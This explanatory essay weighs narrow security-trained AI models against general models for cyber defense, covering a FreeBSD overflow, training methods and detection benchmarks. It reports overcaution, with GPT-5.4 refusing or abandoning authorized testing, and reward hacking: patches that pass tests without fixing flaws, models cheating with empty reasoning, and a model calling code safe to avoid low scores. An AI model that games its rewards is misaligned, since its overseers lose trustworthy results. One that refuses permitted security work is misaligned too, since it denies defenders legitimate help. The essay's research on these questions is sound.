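# Narrow security models versus general AI models for cyber defense

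## What the strategy proposes and what it assumes

Cyber defense means protecting computers, software and networks from people who try to break into them, steal from them or shut them down. Much of this work is looking for mistakes in code, which large AI models have become good at. Defenders use these models to find and repair flaws in software, and attackers use them too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of AI risks, finds that many of the same capabilities serve both sides. It leaves open which side gains more, but says this depends partly on choices about who gets access to which models.

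One such choice is whether to give defenders a *general model*, a large AI model trained for all kinds of work, including security, or a narrow security model, which is trained or adjusted specifically for security. Supporters of the narrow-model strategy want AI that is strong at defense and of little use for attack, and they want defenders to have it before attackers have anything as good. Whether this is possible depends on what attackers and defenders each do with a security flaw, and how much of that work is the same.

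### One bug, from discovery to patch

FreeBSD is a free operating system that many servers run. On 26 March 2026, the FreeBSD project published a security advisory about a flaw in all supported versions (FreeBSD, 2026). The advisory credits Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at the AI developer Anthropic, with finding the flaw "using Claude", Anthropic's general model.

The flaw was in code that checks requests to a file server, a program that lets other machines on a network read and write files. Each request carries a credential, a block of data the sender supplies to identify itself. According to Anthropic's *ANT-2026-MVVACQKN*, the company's technical write-up of the bug, the code set aside 128 bytes of memory, wrote 32 bytes of its own there, and then copied the credential into the remaining 96. But an earlier check allowed credentials of up to 400 bytes, so a sender could write up to 304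 bytes of their choosing past the end of the reserved space, overwriting adjacent data that included the record of which instruction to run next. This could happen before the machine had checked that the message was genuine.

Programmers call this mistake a buffer overflow. It is a *vulnerability*, a flaw in software that could let someone break its security. Until Carlini reported it, it was also a *zero-day*, a vulnerability the software's makers do not yet know about. The flaw was 17 years old, according to *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Autonomously Discovers, Exploits Zero-Days* in the trade publication SecureWorld.

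Discovery alone yields only a suspicion. Someone reads the code and believes that the copy can overflow, but a check elsewhere might catch the long credential first. The *false positive rate* measures this kind of error as the share of sound code that a detector wrongly flags as vulnerable. A *proof of concept* (PoC) is a minimal demonstration that a vulnerability is real. Here it could be as little as one request with an overlong credential that crashes a test machine.

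An *exploit* is a working attack built on a vulnerability, and it goes well beyond a crash. Claude Mythos Preview, a general model that Anthropic released only to selected organizations in April 2026, wrote one for FreeBSD's file server. According to Anthropic, the exploit chains together 20 fragments of code already in the system, spreads the chain over several network packets, and gives full control of the machine to someone with no account on it. SecureWorld identifies the underlying bug as the one in the March advisory. Anthropic's researchers have also built *scaffolds*, the tools, instructions and checks around a model that let it work as an agent. With these scaffolds, Mythos Preview turns vulnerabilities into exploits without human help.

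A *patch* is a change to software that removes a vulnerability. The FreeBSD developer markj (2026) wrote the patch for *rpcsec_gss* on 24 March. It makes the code check that the credential fits before copying it.

The person who writes the patch and the person who writes the exploit both need to know which function copies the data, that the space is too small, how long a credential can get, and that a stranger can reach this code without logging in. The note that accompanies the patch states all of this in four sentences. Security people call such knowledge *dual-use* because it is useful for both defense and attack. Publishing a patch gives it to everyone at once, while machines without the patch remain vulnerable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), AI companies have reported that state-linked and criminal groups use models to analyse disclosed vulnerabilities,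 and the time left to fix a flaw after disclosure is only days in some cases.

Once a flaw has been analyzed, patching it and exploiting it take different skills. The file server's patch needed one extra check, while the exploit required skill in arranging memory and code fragments, which the repair did not. The strategy would be well founded if a model could do the analysis without having that skill. But defenders sometimes want the exploit too, because it can show that a flaw is serious enough to fix immediately. Companies hire testers to attack their networks for this kind of evidence.

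### What an attack costs and what preventing it costs

The contest between attackers and defenders is usually called the *offense-defense balance*, a term from military studies. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) defines it as the comparative investment each side needs to win. The balance favors offense if, for every dollar an attacker spends on getting in, the defender must spend more than a dollar to keep them out. Garfinkel and Dafoe applied the idea to cybersecurity in 2019 and asked how the balance changes as both sides spend more.

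One old argument favors the attacker, who needs only one critical flaw, while the defender does not know which one it will be. Another old argument favors the defender, because a break-in usually takes several steps and the defender may notice any of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* gives both arguments and calls it unclear how AI will change the balance.

On the attacker's side, costs are certainly falling. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, cite an estimate by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that one full attempt by an AI model on a simulated company network cost about £65. But that is the price of an attempt, and what matters to an attacker is the price of a success. Suppose, with odds invented for the sake of the example, that one attempt in a hundred gets in. A break-in then costs £6,500 in model use. A defender who cuts the odds to one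 in a thousand has raised the price to £65,000, even though an attempt costs the same £65 as before. Patching and better detection both work on the odds. Woodward and Rogoyski think AI's overall effect on the balance is more mixed than the headlines suggest. (They look only at general models, and leave specialized security AI out of scope.)

A cheaper way of finding flaws may not help defenders if attackers get it too, because it lowers costs for both sides and could leave the ratio between them about the same. To shift the balance toward defense, defenders need either a model whose skills are more useful to them than to attackers or a model that attackers cannot get, and the strategy tries to provide both.

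### Two kinds of specialist

People use "specialist" for two things that have little in common. A *small specialist* is a model with a few billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) that is trained mainly for security tasks. One example is Foundation-Sec-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model that the networking company Cisco released in April 2025. Cisco made it by further training a small general model from Meta on security texts. It is an *open-weight model*, which means anyone can download, run and modify it.

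Part of the appeal is that a hospital or a bank can run such a model on its own hardware, so it doesn't have to show its code to an outside company and nobody can switch the model off remotely. The risk of losing access became clear in June 2026, when the US Department of Commerce required licences before Anthropic could provide its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from domestic ones, so it disabled the models for everybody, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount.

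A *tuned variant* is a frontier general model that its developer has trained further for security work, usually to refuse less and sometimes to do more. A *refusal* is a request declined either by the model itself or by a *safeguard filter*, a separate system with which the provider screens requests and answers and can block them. Honest defenders often run into refusals, because a request to test a flaw looks much the same whoever sends it. OpenAI announced a tuned variant called GPT-5.4-Cyber on 14 April 2026. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) describes it as a version of GPT-5.4 with a lower threshold for accepting legitimate security work and with new skills, such as analyzing compiled programs without their source code. OpenAI offered it only to vetted security vendors, organizations and researchers. Within a month, OpenAI opened a limited preview of a successor,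 announced in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026).

Small specialist models and tuned variants of general models differ most in why they might be considered safe. The case for a small specialist is that it cannot do much damage, whoever has it. That argument doesn't apply to a tuned variant, which is more dangerous in the wrong hands than the model it came from because it refuses less. Its safety depends on vetting who gets access. OpenAI accepts this and holds that models it has made more permissive for security work need more restrictive deployment.

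### The four claims

The strategy bundles together four claims that evidence can test separately:

1. Specialists defend at least as well as general models.
2. Specialists help attackers less than general models do.
3. Developers can build defensive skill without building offensive skill.
4. Giving defenders access first buys useful time.

For the claim about defense, the fair comparison is between a specialist model and whatever general model the same defender could get for the same money, with an equally good scaffold. A small specialist might do worse than a frontier model on any single file and still be the better buy if the defender can afford to run it on a million files.

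The claim about attackers also needs a baseline, which is what attackers already have. If they can download an open-weight general model that writes better exploits than the specialist does, then keeping exploit skill out of the specialist hurts defenders without hindering attackers. For a tuned variant, the claim makes sense only if it covers the whole arrangement, including vetting and monitoring.

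Separating defensive from offensive skill looks like the hardest of the four, because attackers and defenders could both use much of the FreeBSD analysis. But the strategy may not need a clean separation. It might be enough for a model to be much better at finding and fixing flaws than at the long series of steps needed to turn a flaw into an attack.

The last claim concerns *staged access*, giving vetted defenders a capability before, or instead of, the general public. The benefit is a *head start*, the time between defenders getting a capability and attackers getting an equal one. Nobody involved expects the head start to last. OpenAI's action plan, *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), treats the global spread of advanced cyber capability as almost certain, and asks whether democratic societies can turn a temporary lead into a lasting advantage before that happens. The head start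 would be of little use if defenders only collected bug reports and installed no patches.

Any one of these claims can fail while the others hold. Anthropic staged access to Mythos Preview, a general model, by releasing it to selected organizations, while Cisco released a specialist model to everyone. The claims are also in tension. If defensive and offensive skill turn out to be inseparable, a small specialist could still help attackers less by being weaker at everything, but it would probably defend less well too. A tuned variant avoids that trade-off, but its safety depends entirely on who gets access.

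### Where the idea comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the general principle in *Existential Risks* (2002). He argued that bans on technology are leaky, and that some technologies are so destructive that a single leak would be disastrous. But people can influence the order in which technologies arrive. He therefore proposed differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the others, so that defenses are in place before many independent powers can attack. Bostrom wrote that an advance that helps offense and defense equally is neutral for security, unless a responsible country makes it and so widens its lead over potential enemies. Bug-finding AI looks much like such an advance, and the argument for giving it to defenders first is roughly Bostrom's exception for responsible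 countries.

In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) considers how to keep such an advance in the right hands. People can copy software, but they can also use it remotely without receiving a copy. Developers who keep a model on their own servers can apply what Shevlane calls use controls, which govern who may do what with it. They can also control modification and reproduction, so that users can't retrain or copy the model to get around the rules. Developers lose most of this control if they release the software itself. Shevlane argues that practical know-how has no "sweet spot" at which people know enough for the good uses only. Researchers at Microsoft once released a chatbot without the final piece of code that makes it produce text, because they worried about what it might write, but users could find substitutes for the missing code online.

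Shevlane points out that people can modify even a system designed only for beneficial purposes to serve harmful ones. This is a problem for small, specialized open-weight models, because if a developer leaves out exploit writing, someone else could train it back in.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, reached a similar goal because he distrusts gatekeepers. In 2023 he proposed "d/acc", where the d stands primarily for defensive, but also for decentralized, democratic and differential. His follow-up essay, *d/acc* (2025), calls for tools that are inherently better for protection than for destruction, so that safety does not depend on good people being in charge. This requires defensive skills to be separable from offensive ones, and it fits badly with a company deciding who counts as a defender. Buterin also addressed the objection he found most compelling,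 that if very powerful AI is only a few years off, someone must slow down harmful technology as well as speed up beneficial technology. One of his answers was to make the owners of equipment that an AI hacks into legally liable, which would give them a reason to secure it beforehand.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, applied these ideas to cybersecurity in 2025 under the name differential access. The strategy aims to give defenders an advantage by shaping who can use AI with advanced cyber capabilities. It would promote access to modest capabilities as widely as possible and restrict the most dangerous ones to a few chosen defenders. The institute also warned against too much caution, because attackers may steal a strong model or build their own, and defenders who never had one would be unprepared.

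The researchers who introduced the term later compared, in Lawfare, how the two leading companies had applied the idea. Anthropic had restricted access to a small group, while OpenAI argued for wider distribution with graduated safeguards, which it calls "controlled acceleration". The researchers judged that neither company had a concrete plan for turning access to a model into protection for the organizations that need it most.

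## How a general model is turned into a security specialist

Every specialist described here began as a general model. Training a language model from scratch takes trillions of words, and most of what the model learns from them, such as grammar and programming languages, is as useful in security as anywhere else. Developers therefore start with an existing model. They can train it on more text, show it solved problems, reward it for results, or train it to refuse fewer requests. They can also leave the model unchanged and build security tools around it.

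### Continued pretraining on security text

A language model first learns by predicting text, a stage developers call *pretraining*. Given the start of a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next *token*, a word or piece of a word. Training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that came next in the passage. *Continued pretraining* trains the model further with the same objective, but on text from a single field.

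Cisco made Foundation-Sec-8B this way from Meta's Llama 3.1-8B. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team collected the training text. A crawler started from security websites, followed links only from relevant pages, and collected four tebibytes of raw material. Filtering with a list of about 800 security terms let through too much, so the team also trained a small classifier on 26,000 documents labeled by one of Google's models. About 0.6% of the material passed the filters, leaving 5.1 billion tokens (a later Cisco report gives 8 billion). The team didn't rely on ready-made web collections because their filters throw out public vulnerability records, which contain so much code and so many abbreviations that software doesn't recognize them as English.

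The gains were uneven. The score rose from 63.0% to 72.0% on a test of identifying the type of programming mistake behind a vulnerability, and from 62.3% to 66.2% on multiple-choice questions about threats. Scores on two broader security quizzes barely changed, with one staying at 84.8% and the other falling from 73.5% to 72.3%. Llama's earlier training had apparently covered much of that material already.

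Training on carefully prepared text can work better than training on a larger amount of raw text. In *MiST*, Ovadia, Ben Zaken and colleagues (2026) used a general model to rewrite a small set of trusted security documents as paraphrases, textbook chapters, and questions with answers. The same model graded the results, and the team dropped anything that scored below 8 out of 10. An eight-billion-parameter model trained on this material beat, in nearly every test, one trained on about twice as much raw security text. The whole job ran on one machine with eight graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. The team acknowledges that a model grading its own writing may miss its own mistakes.

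### Fine-tuning on worked examples

In *supervised fine-tuning*, the developer supplies problems with good answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce those answers. This can take few resources. Lily-Cybersecurity-7B, for example, was fine-tuned on 22,000 handwritten question-and-answer pairs. But few people can write thousands of careful analyses of vulnerable code, so developers often have a larger model write them. This method is called *distillation*, and the larger model is called the teacher and the smaller one the student.

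VulnLLM-R is a seven-billion-parameter model for finding vulnerabilities. Nie, Li and colleagues (2025), in *VulnLLM-R*, built it from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small general model from Alibaba, in these steps:

1. They collected about 13,000 pieces of code, roughly half of them vulnerable, each with a label giving the right verdict.
2. They asked two larger open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, to analyze each piece eight times. They kept only analyses that reached the right verdict, and of those the shortest.
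3. Where every attempt failed, they wrote advice for that type of flaw and asked again. For flaws that let a user reach files outside a permitted folder, for instance, the advice was to check how the program cleans up file paths. This yielded about 30% more usable examples.
4. They removed the advice from the prompts and trained the student to produce the analyses without it.
5. They had DeepSeek-R1 condense the analyses and trained the student again on the short versions, which made it faster.

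The advice helps explain how a student model can outperform its teachers, as VulnLLM-R did in its developers' tests. The teachers needed hints to identify some flaws, and the student learned to identify them without hints.

The choice of non-vulnerable code also mattered. When the team used only patched versions of vulnerable functions, the student learned to look for superficial signs of a patch, often a single added line. Adding ordinary code that had never been vulnerable reduced this habit, but general programming exercises did not help.

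### Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards

*Reinforcement learning* trains a model by scoring its attempts, so it doesn't require example answers. The model tries the same problem several times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the attempts that scored above average more likely and the others less likely. Cisco used five attempts per problem for a later version of its model. If all attempts get the same score, the model learns nothing from that problem, so the developer needs problems that the model solves only some of the time.

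A crash makes a good reward because a computer can check it. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes training on bugs from OSS-Fuzz, a service that tests open-source software and has tens of thousands of confirmed cases. The model gets a program and a description of one bug, and must build an input that triggers it. A complex program may crash in dozens of other ways, so the reward requires the right type of crash in the right function. An older check required the input to crash the vulnerable version but not the patched one, which rejects correct answers if the patch was incomplete.

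MiMo-V2.6 is a general model, so this kind of training is not limited to specialist models. Xiaomi describes the skill as a foundation for writing exploits, but defenders need it just as much to write a proof of concept. The company spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for the larger of its two models, which covered security among several subjects.

The obvious reward for a patch is whether the repaired program passes its tests. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, finds that this suits ordinary bug repair but good tests are often missing for security flaws. Developers then fall back on comparing the patch with a known good one. Tests can also accept a wrong repair. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) used AI models to look for patches that pass the tests but behave differently from the correct one. Claude Sonnet 4 found one for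 22.4% of 49 ordinary coding tasks, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 for 57.8%. The problem is probably worse for security patches, because most tests check that software works for honest users, and a patch could pass them all without fixing the flaw.

Finding flaws is even harder to reward, because a verdict of "vulnerable" can't be checked by running it. Nie and colleagues tried reinforcement learning on VulnLLM-R after its fine-tuning, giving full marks only when both the verdict and the type of flaw were right. The model got worse and began to miss many more vulnerabilities. The team suspects that calling code safe had become the easy way to avoid a low score. *Graph Is the Verifier* (2026) describes a reward that also scores the evidence a model cites from the code, and gives partial credit for naming a closely related type of flaw.

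### What the drift penalty does

Reinforcement learning can push a model a long way from where it started, so developers often subtract a penalty for drifting. Training then tries to maximize

E[r] − β·KL(π‖π₀)

Here π is the model in training, treated as a set of probabilities over possible answers, and π₀ is a frozen copy of the starting model. r is the reward for an answer, for example 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and E[r] is the average reward for π's answers over the training problems. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far π has moved from π₀. For one problem, it is the sum of π(y)·log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over all possible answers y. It is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows quickly when π often gives answers that π₀ almost never gives. The number β sets how much a given divergence subtracts from the reward.

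With pass-or-fail rewards, the best possible result multiplies the model's odds of passing by exactly e^(1/β). If a model starts out solving a problem 10% of the time, its best possible success rate is 23% with β at 1, 45% with β at 0.5, and 94% with β at 0.2. A higher β therefore keeps the model closer to its original behavior and limits how much it can learn and specialize.

Cisco used a β of 0.02 for Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report*). At that setting, the penalty hardly limits how often the model can succeed. It mainly discourages changes that earn no reward, and among successful answers it favors those that were already likely. Here π₀ was the model after fine-tuning on about two million examples, so the penalty did nothing to keep the trained model close to the original Llama.

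Reinforcement learning raised this model's score on matching vulnerabilities to types of mistake from 69.5% to 75.3%, while its score on a general programming test fell from 82.3% to 79.9%. Yang and colleagues credit the penalty and the small scale of the training for keeping such losses minor, but comparing scores before and after training can't show how much each contributed. Despite the penalty, the model also learned to cheat by giving correct answers with empty or nonsensical reasoning, because the reward depended only on the answer. The team had to add a separate penalty for such reasoning.

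### Catastrophic forgetting

A model stores old and new skills in the same parameters, so training it on new skills can damage old ones, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. The loss was mild for Foundation-Sec-8B. Kassianik and colleagues gave it MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in 57 subjects, and it scored 59.3%, compared with 61.7% for Llama before the security training.

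The chat version seems to have lost more. Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) report in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* that it scored 60.2% on MMLU, against 67.9% for Meta's chat version of Llama. Cisco and Meta each did their own chat training, so this is not a strict before-and-after comparison. In a later Cisco evaluation, the gap between models of the same names was 3.8 points instead of 7.7, so the size of the loss is uncertain. Cisco's chat version did better than Meta's at following instructions.

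Forgetting is also partly avoidable. Ovadia and colleagues mixed general examples into every stage of training, and their 32-billion-parameter model went from 81.6% to 82.1% on MMLU while its security scores rose. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) found low to moderate forgetting after continued pretraining on code or mathematics, with less in larger models.

The drift penalty is computed only on answers to the training problems, so it is not obvious why it should protect a model's knowledge of, say, history. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) offer an explanation in *RL's Razor*. They trained a small general model on mathematics, chemistry or tool use, then tested it on unrelated subjects. The further the model had drifted on the new task, the more it had forgotten elsewhere. They measured drift as KL(π₀‖π), the opposite direction from the penalty, which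 gives somewhat different numbers. Drift accounted for about 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models, and 96% in a toy experiment with images.

Reinforcement learning also caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning in these experiments, even without a penalty. This is probably because the model learns from its own attempts, which are answers it was already fairly likely to give. Worked examples from a teacher can change its behavior much more. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) likewise found more forgetting after supervised fine-tuning. The penalty controlled by β is therefore one of several ways to limit forgetting, and Xiaomi's published training objective doesn't include it. None of these forgetting experiments involved security tasks, but the explanation isn't specific to any subject.

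### Training a model to refuse less

A developer can also change which requests a model refuses. The developer can collect refused requests that security professionals consider routine, write a full answer to each, and fine-tune the model on them. It can also train the model on pairs of answers, one helpful and one a refusal, to favor the helpful one. A developer that hosts the model can also loosen the safeguard filter, which requires no training.

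Refusals can block a lot of defenders' work. In *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 to test web applications they had built for the purpose, and it refused in two or three of every five runs. They have a stake in the result, since the paper promotes their own security models.

A model that refuses fewer requests is not necessarily more skilled. WhiteRabbitNeo is a family of Llama models that its makers left uncensored and tuned for offensive security work. Kassianik and colleagues compared two of these with the original Llama models of the same size, and each scored within one percentage point of its original on all four security tests. These tests measure knowledge, so WhiteRabbitNeo could still be better at writing exploits.

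Developers can change a model's skill and willingness together, as OpenAI did with its cyber variants. Dahiya and colleagues trained two models from the same open 80-billion-parameter model. The attack model learned from records of authorized exploit discovery, and the defense model learned from records of diagnosing and patching flaws. The defense model tends to call code sound in uncertain cases. The team considers it impossible to optimize one model for both jobs, because a model that avoids false alarms would refuse to write exploits. That doesn't follow, because how much evidence a model needs before it reports a flaw doesn't determine which requests it accepts.

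### A scaffold around an unchanged model

A scaffold can make a general model behave like a specialist without extra training. VulnLLM-R's scaffold first maps which functions in a program call which others. For each function that outside input can reach, it then gives the model the function's code and the code on three randomly chosen paths leading to it. The model can request other functions by name for a limited number of rounds. Nie and colleagues ran two unmodified commercial models, OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in the same scaffold.

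A scaffold can also contain professional know-how. Dahiya and colleagues wrote a separate testing procedure for each family of web flaws. To check whether one customer can read another's data, for example, the scaffold keeps two customer accounts and an administrator account logged in and compares what each can access. General models found 4–8% of the planted flaws with only a simple prompt, and 10–19% with a browser and standard testing tools. With the written procedures, detection was above 50%, but the team counted this by family of flaw, so the figure is not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

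The scaffold worked with Claude and Gemini models, but GPT-5.4 kept stopping partway because it treated the testing as a security risk. A scaffold doesn't change the model's parameters, so it causes no forgetting, but each job takes many calls to the model, which the user pays for. Developers can also combine training with a scaffold, as the VulnLLM-R team did by recording o3 at work in their scaffold and training their small model on the recordings.

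### Narrow skill, narrow permission and narrow use

A "narrow" model can therefore be narrow in skill, permission or use. A model with narrow skill is unusually good at security for its size, but not necessarily bad at everything else. Foundation-Sec-8B kept about 96% of Llama's general-knowledge score, and its small size probably limits it more than its training does. A model with narrow permission, such as a tuned variant, refuses fewer requests in one field but usually keeps its general abilities, such as writing essays or ordinary software. A model with narrow use is a general model that a scaffold applies to one job, though it could do any other.

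| Route | Skill | Willingness to help | Cost | Where the model can run | What is narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining | More security knowledge, sometimes a small loss elsewhere | Not the aim, but may shift | One large machine or a cluster for training; running cost about the same | No change | Skill |
| Fine-tuning on a larger model's examples | Better at the chosen task | Changes if the examples cover requests the model used to refuse | Teacher's answers plus training; a small student is cheap to run | Puts the skill in a model small enough for one GPU | Skill |
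| Reinforcement learning | Better at whatever the reward checks | Not the aim, but may shift | Many attempts per problem; millions of dollars for a large general model | No change | Skill, if the rewards are only for security |
| Training to refuse less | Little change unless the developer adds skills; general abilities usually remain | Higher for security work | Extra training, plus vetting if access is restricted | No technical change, but the developer may keep it on its own servers | Permission |
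| Scaffold around an unchanged model | Better results from the same model | No change | No training, but more model calls per job | No change | Use |

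## Small specialists against general models at finding and fixing flaws

The strategy's first claim is that specialists defend at least as well as general models, and the answer depends on the kind of defensive work. Stanislav Fort, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* (April 2026), splits that work into stages:

- *Scanning* means going through a large codebase to pick out the functions (named blocks of code that each do one job) that deserve a closer look.
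- *Detection* means deciding whether a given piece of code has a flaw.
- *Triage* means separating real flaws from false alarms and judging how serious they are.
- *Patching* means removing the flaw without breaking anything else.

Two comparisons from spring 2026 address the claim, though neither tests a small specialist in the strict sense. The security company SuperIntel tested two security-trained models with 80 billion parameters each. AISLE, the security company Fort founded, tested small and mid-priced general models without special security training.

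### Detection in single functions

Dahiya and colleagues, who all work at SuperIntel, published *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* in May 2026. They tested six general models and SuperIntel's defense model on 150 functions in C, Java and Python, of which 78 had a known flaw and 72 were sound. Each model had to classify each function as vulnerable or not and identify the type of flaw.

| Model | Flaws caught (of 78) | Sound functions flagged (of 72) | False positive rate |
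|---|---|---|---|
| SuperIntel defense model | 66 | 7 | 9.7% |
| Codex 5.3 | 64 | 11 | 15.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70 | 20 | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.4 (without step-by-step reasoning) | 58 | 24 | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71 | 26 | 36.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72 | 31 | 43.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70 | 33 | 45.8% |

The paper's summary gives the general models' false positive rates as 10–50%. The specialist's lead over Codex 5.3, OpenAI's coding model, is only four functions out of 72, which could easily be chance. Its lead over the other five models is too large to easily be chance.

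Part of the lead comes from the defense model's tendency to label code as sound in uncertain cases. It found five fewer flaws than Claude Opus 4.7 but raised 19 fewer false alarms. A general model might make a similar tradeoff if told to report only flaws it was sure of, but every model in this test got identical instructions. Dahiya and colleagues also didn't report a score for the original 80-billion-parameter model, so readers can't tell how much the security training improved the results.

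*LLMs in Code Vulnerability Analysis* (Sultana, Afreen and Eisty, 2026) compared a code-specialized version with a general version in each of five families of open-weight models, most with seven or eight billion parameters. With prompting alone, the code versions did better on the harder tasks, but the general versions came close. Fine-tuning on labeled flaws helped more consistently. The best detection score, 93% on a measure that accounts for both missed flaws and false alarms, came from a fine-tuned general model with eight billion parameters. These models date from 2023 to early 2025, but the result supports training a small model on the exact job it will do.

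### False alarms when flaws are rare

About half the functions in SuperIntel's test had flaws. In real software nearly all functions are sound, so the same false positive rate would produce many more false alarms for each real flaw found. Sultana and colleagues started with a collection in which about 4.5% of functions were vulnerable, then balanced the numbers of vulnerable and sound functions before testing detection.

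Suppose a program has 100,000 functions, 50 of them flawed, and a detector catches 45 of those 50, or 90%. With a false positive rate of 9.7%, it also flags about 9,700 of the 99,950 sound functions. Its *precision*, the share of flagged functions that are flawed, is 45 out of about 9,740, or 0.46%. With a false positive rate of 30%, it raises about 30,000 false alarms and its precision is 0.15%. SuperIntel's model had a precision of 90.4% in the company's own test, mostly because flaws were so common there.

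The calculation is easier to follow as odds:

odds that a flagged function is flawed = (flawed ÷ sound functions) × (share of flaws caught ÷ false positive rate)

The odds that a flagged item is a real flaw are 1/1,999 × 0.90/0.097, or about 1 to 215, for the better detector and about 1 to 666 for the worse one. Cutting the false positive rate from 30% to 9.7% therefore improves the odds about threefold, but they are still very low.

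An automatic check could then try to build and run a proof of concept for every flagged function. If the check confirmed 80% of the real flaws and wrongly confirmed 0.1% of the false alarms (both numbers are invented), a confirmation would multiply the odds that a flagged function has a real flaw by 0.80/0.001, or 800.

| | 9.7% false positive rate | 30% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms before the check | about 9,700 | about 30,000 |
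| Precision before the check | 0.46% | 0.15% |
| Real flaws confirmed | 36 | 36 |
| False alarms left | about 10 | about 30 |
| Precision after the check | 79% | 55% |

If a person needs ten minutes per report, the better detector without a check creates about 1,600 hours of human work, compared with about 11 hours for the worse detector with a check. The choice of detector still matters somewhat, because the better one saves the machine time needed to attempt 20,000 more proofs of concept.

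In this example, the check discards 9 of the 45 real flaws. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) also warns against keeping only findings that the model can exploit, because it will fail to exploit some real flaws. Crashes are also a poor test for many flaws. For example, one flaw in SuperIntel's test applications lets a shopper gain money by ordering a negative quantity, without causing a crash. Somebody has to write a separate check for each kind of flaw that doesn't cause a crash.

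### How much comes from the scaffold

SuperIntel's other test can separate the model's effect from the scaffold's. Dahiya and colleagues built five web applications, including an online shop and a bank, with 118 known flaws in total. The models had to find the flaws from outside, without seeing the code.

The paper's counts for each application add up to more than its headline figures of 4–8% with a simple prompt and 10–19% with testing tools. Most of the counts come from Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent.

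| Setup | Model or agent | Flaws found (of 118) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | Claude Code | 17 (14%) |
| Browser and testing tools | Claude Code | 36 (31%) |
| Tools and written testing method | Claude Code | 83 (70%) |
| Tools and written testing method | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48 (41%) |
| Method built into a fixed program | Claude Code | 68 (58%) |

The headline percentages may cover only the online shop and a project-management application, where Claude Code found 4 of 53 flaws with a simple prompt and 10 of 53 with tools. Those rates match the top of each headline range.

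No row in the table uses a security-trained model, so the rise from 17 to 83 is due to the scaffold. The rise may be smaller on other applications, because the people who wrote the testing method also built the ones tested. The choice of general model also mattered. In the same scaffold, Gemini found 48 flaws and reported 45 that didn't exist, and on long runs it stopped following the method and probed at random.

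SuperIntel also ran its own attack model in these scaffolds and describes the results as similar to Claude's, but doesn't give separate counts. The model's main advantage was that, unlike GPT-5.4, it didn't refuse partway through. The similar results are weak evidence because SuperIntel generated some of the model's training data from the applications it used for testing. So security training helped find few or no extra flaws in the web test, though it may have reduced false alarms in the test on single functions, which used no scaffold.

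The fixed program in the last row is a version of the automatic check in the base-rate example. The model proposes an attack, and the program then compares the application's responses to decide whether the attack worked. Dahiya and colleagues write that this step cannot produce false positives, but a program can produce them if its rule is wrong, and elsewhere in the paper they put the step's false positive rate at under 20%.

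### Small general models and the flaws Mythos found

Fort tested how much of Claude Mythos Preview's published bug-finding could be reproduced with cheaper models. He gave eight models the vulnerable function from FreeBSD's file server and told them that the credential came from the network. All eight spotted the overflow. The smallest was GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight general model from OpenAI that uses 3.6 billion of its 20 billion parameters for each token. Others were much bigger, such as DeepSeek R1 with 671 billion.

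A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, another free operating system, was harder to spot. A model has to notice that the code compares two numbers incorrectly when they are very far apart. GPT-OSS-120b, which uses 5.1 billion parameters per token, worked out the whole chain of events. Qwen3 32B, which had rated the FreeBSD flaw correctly, called the OpenBSD code "robust". Fort concludes that ability in this field is uneven, with no model best at everything.

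After Fort published, a reader gave GPT-OSS-20b the patched FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a vulnerability. Fort then ran the patched code through more models. Of the six he tested three times each, only GPT-OSS-120b found no vulnerability in any run, while three reported one every time. The usual explanation was that a negative credential length could get past the new check, but the variable can't hold negative numbers. If a model reports the flaw in both versions, its correct answer on the unpatched code doesn't show that it understands the flaw.

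The main objection to Fort's test is that he had already done the search. FreeBSD's kernel, the core of the system, has about 35,000 files, and the models saw one function. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, tested how much that helped. It ran three leading general models and two Chinese models it classed as open-source eight times each, first on the whole file and then on the single function:

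- With the whole FreeBSD file, GPT-5.4 put the right function first in 2 of 8 runs. Claude Opus 4.6 named it in 7 of 8, but only after naming a wrong one first. The other three models almost always missed it.
- With only the function, all three leading models identified the problem in 8 of 8 runs, and Qwen 3.6-plus did so in 7.

Narrowing the search therefore mattered more than the choice of leading model. Semgrep recommends using conventional software to pick out suspicious code before a model analyzes it, an approach close to what the company sells.

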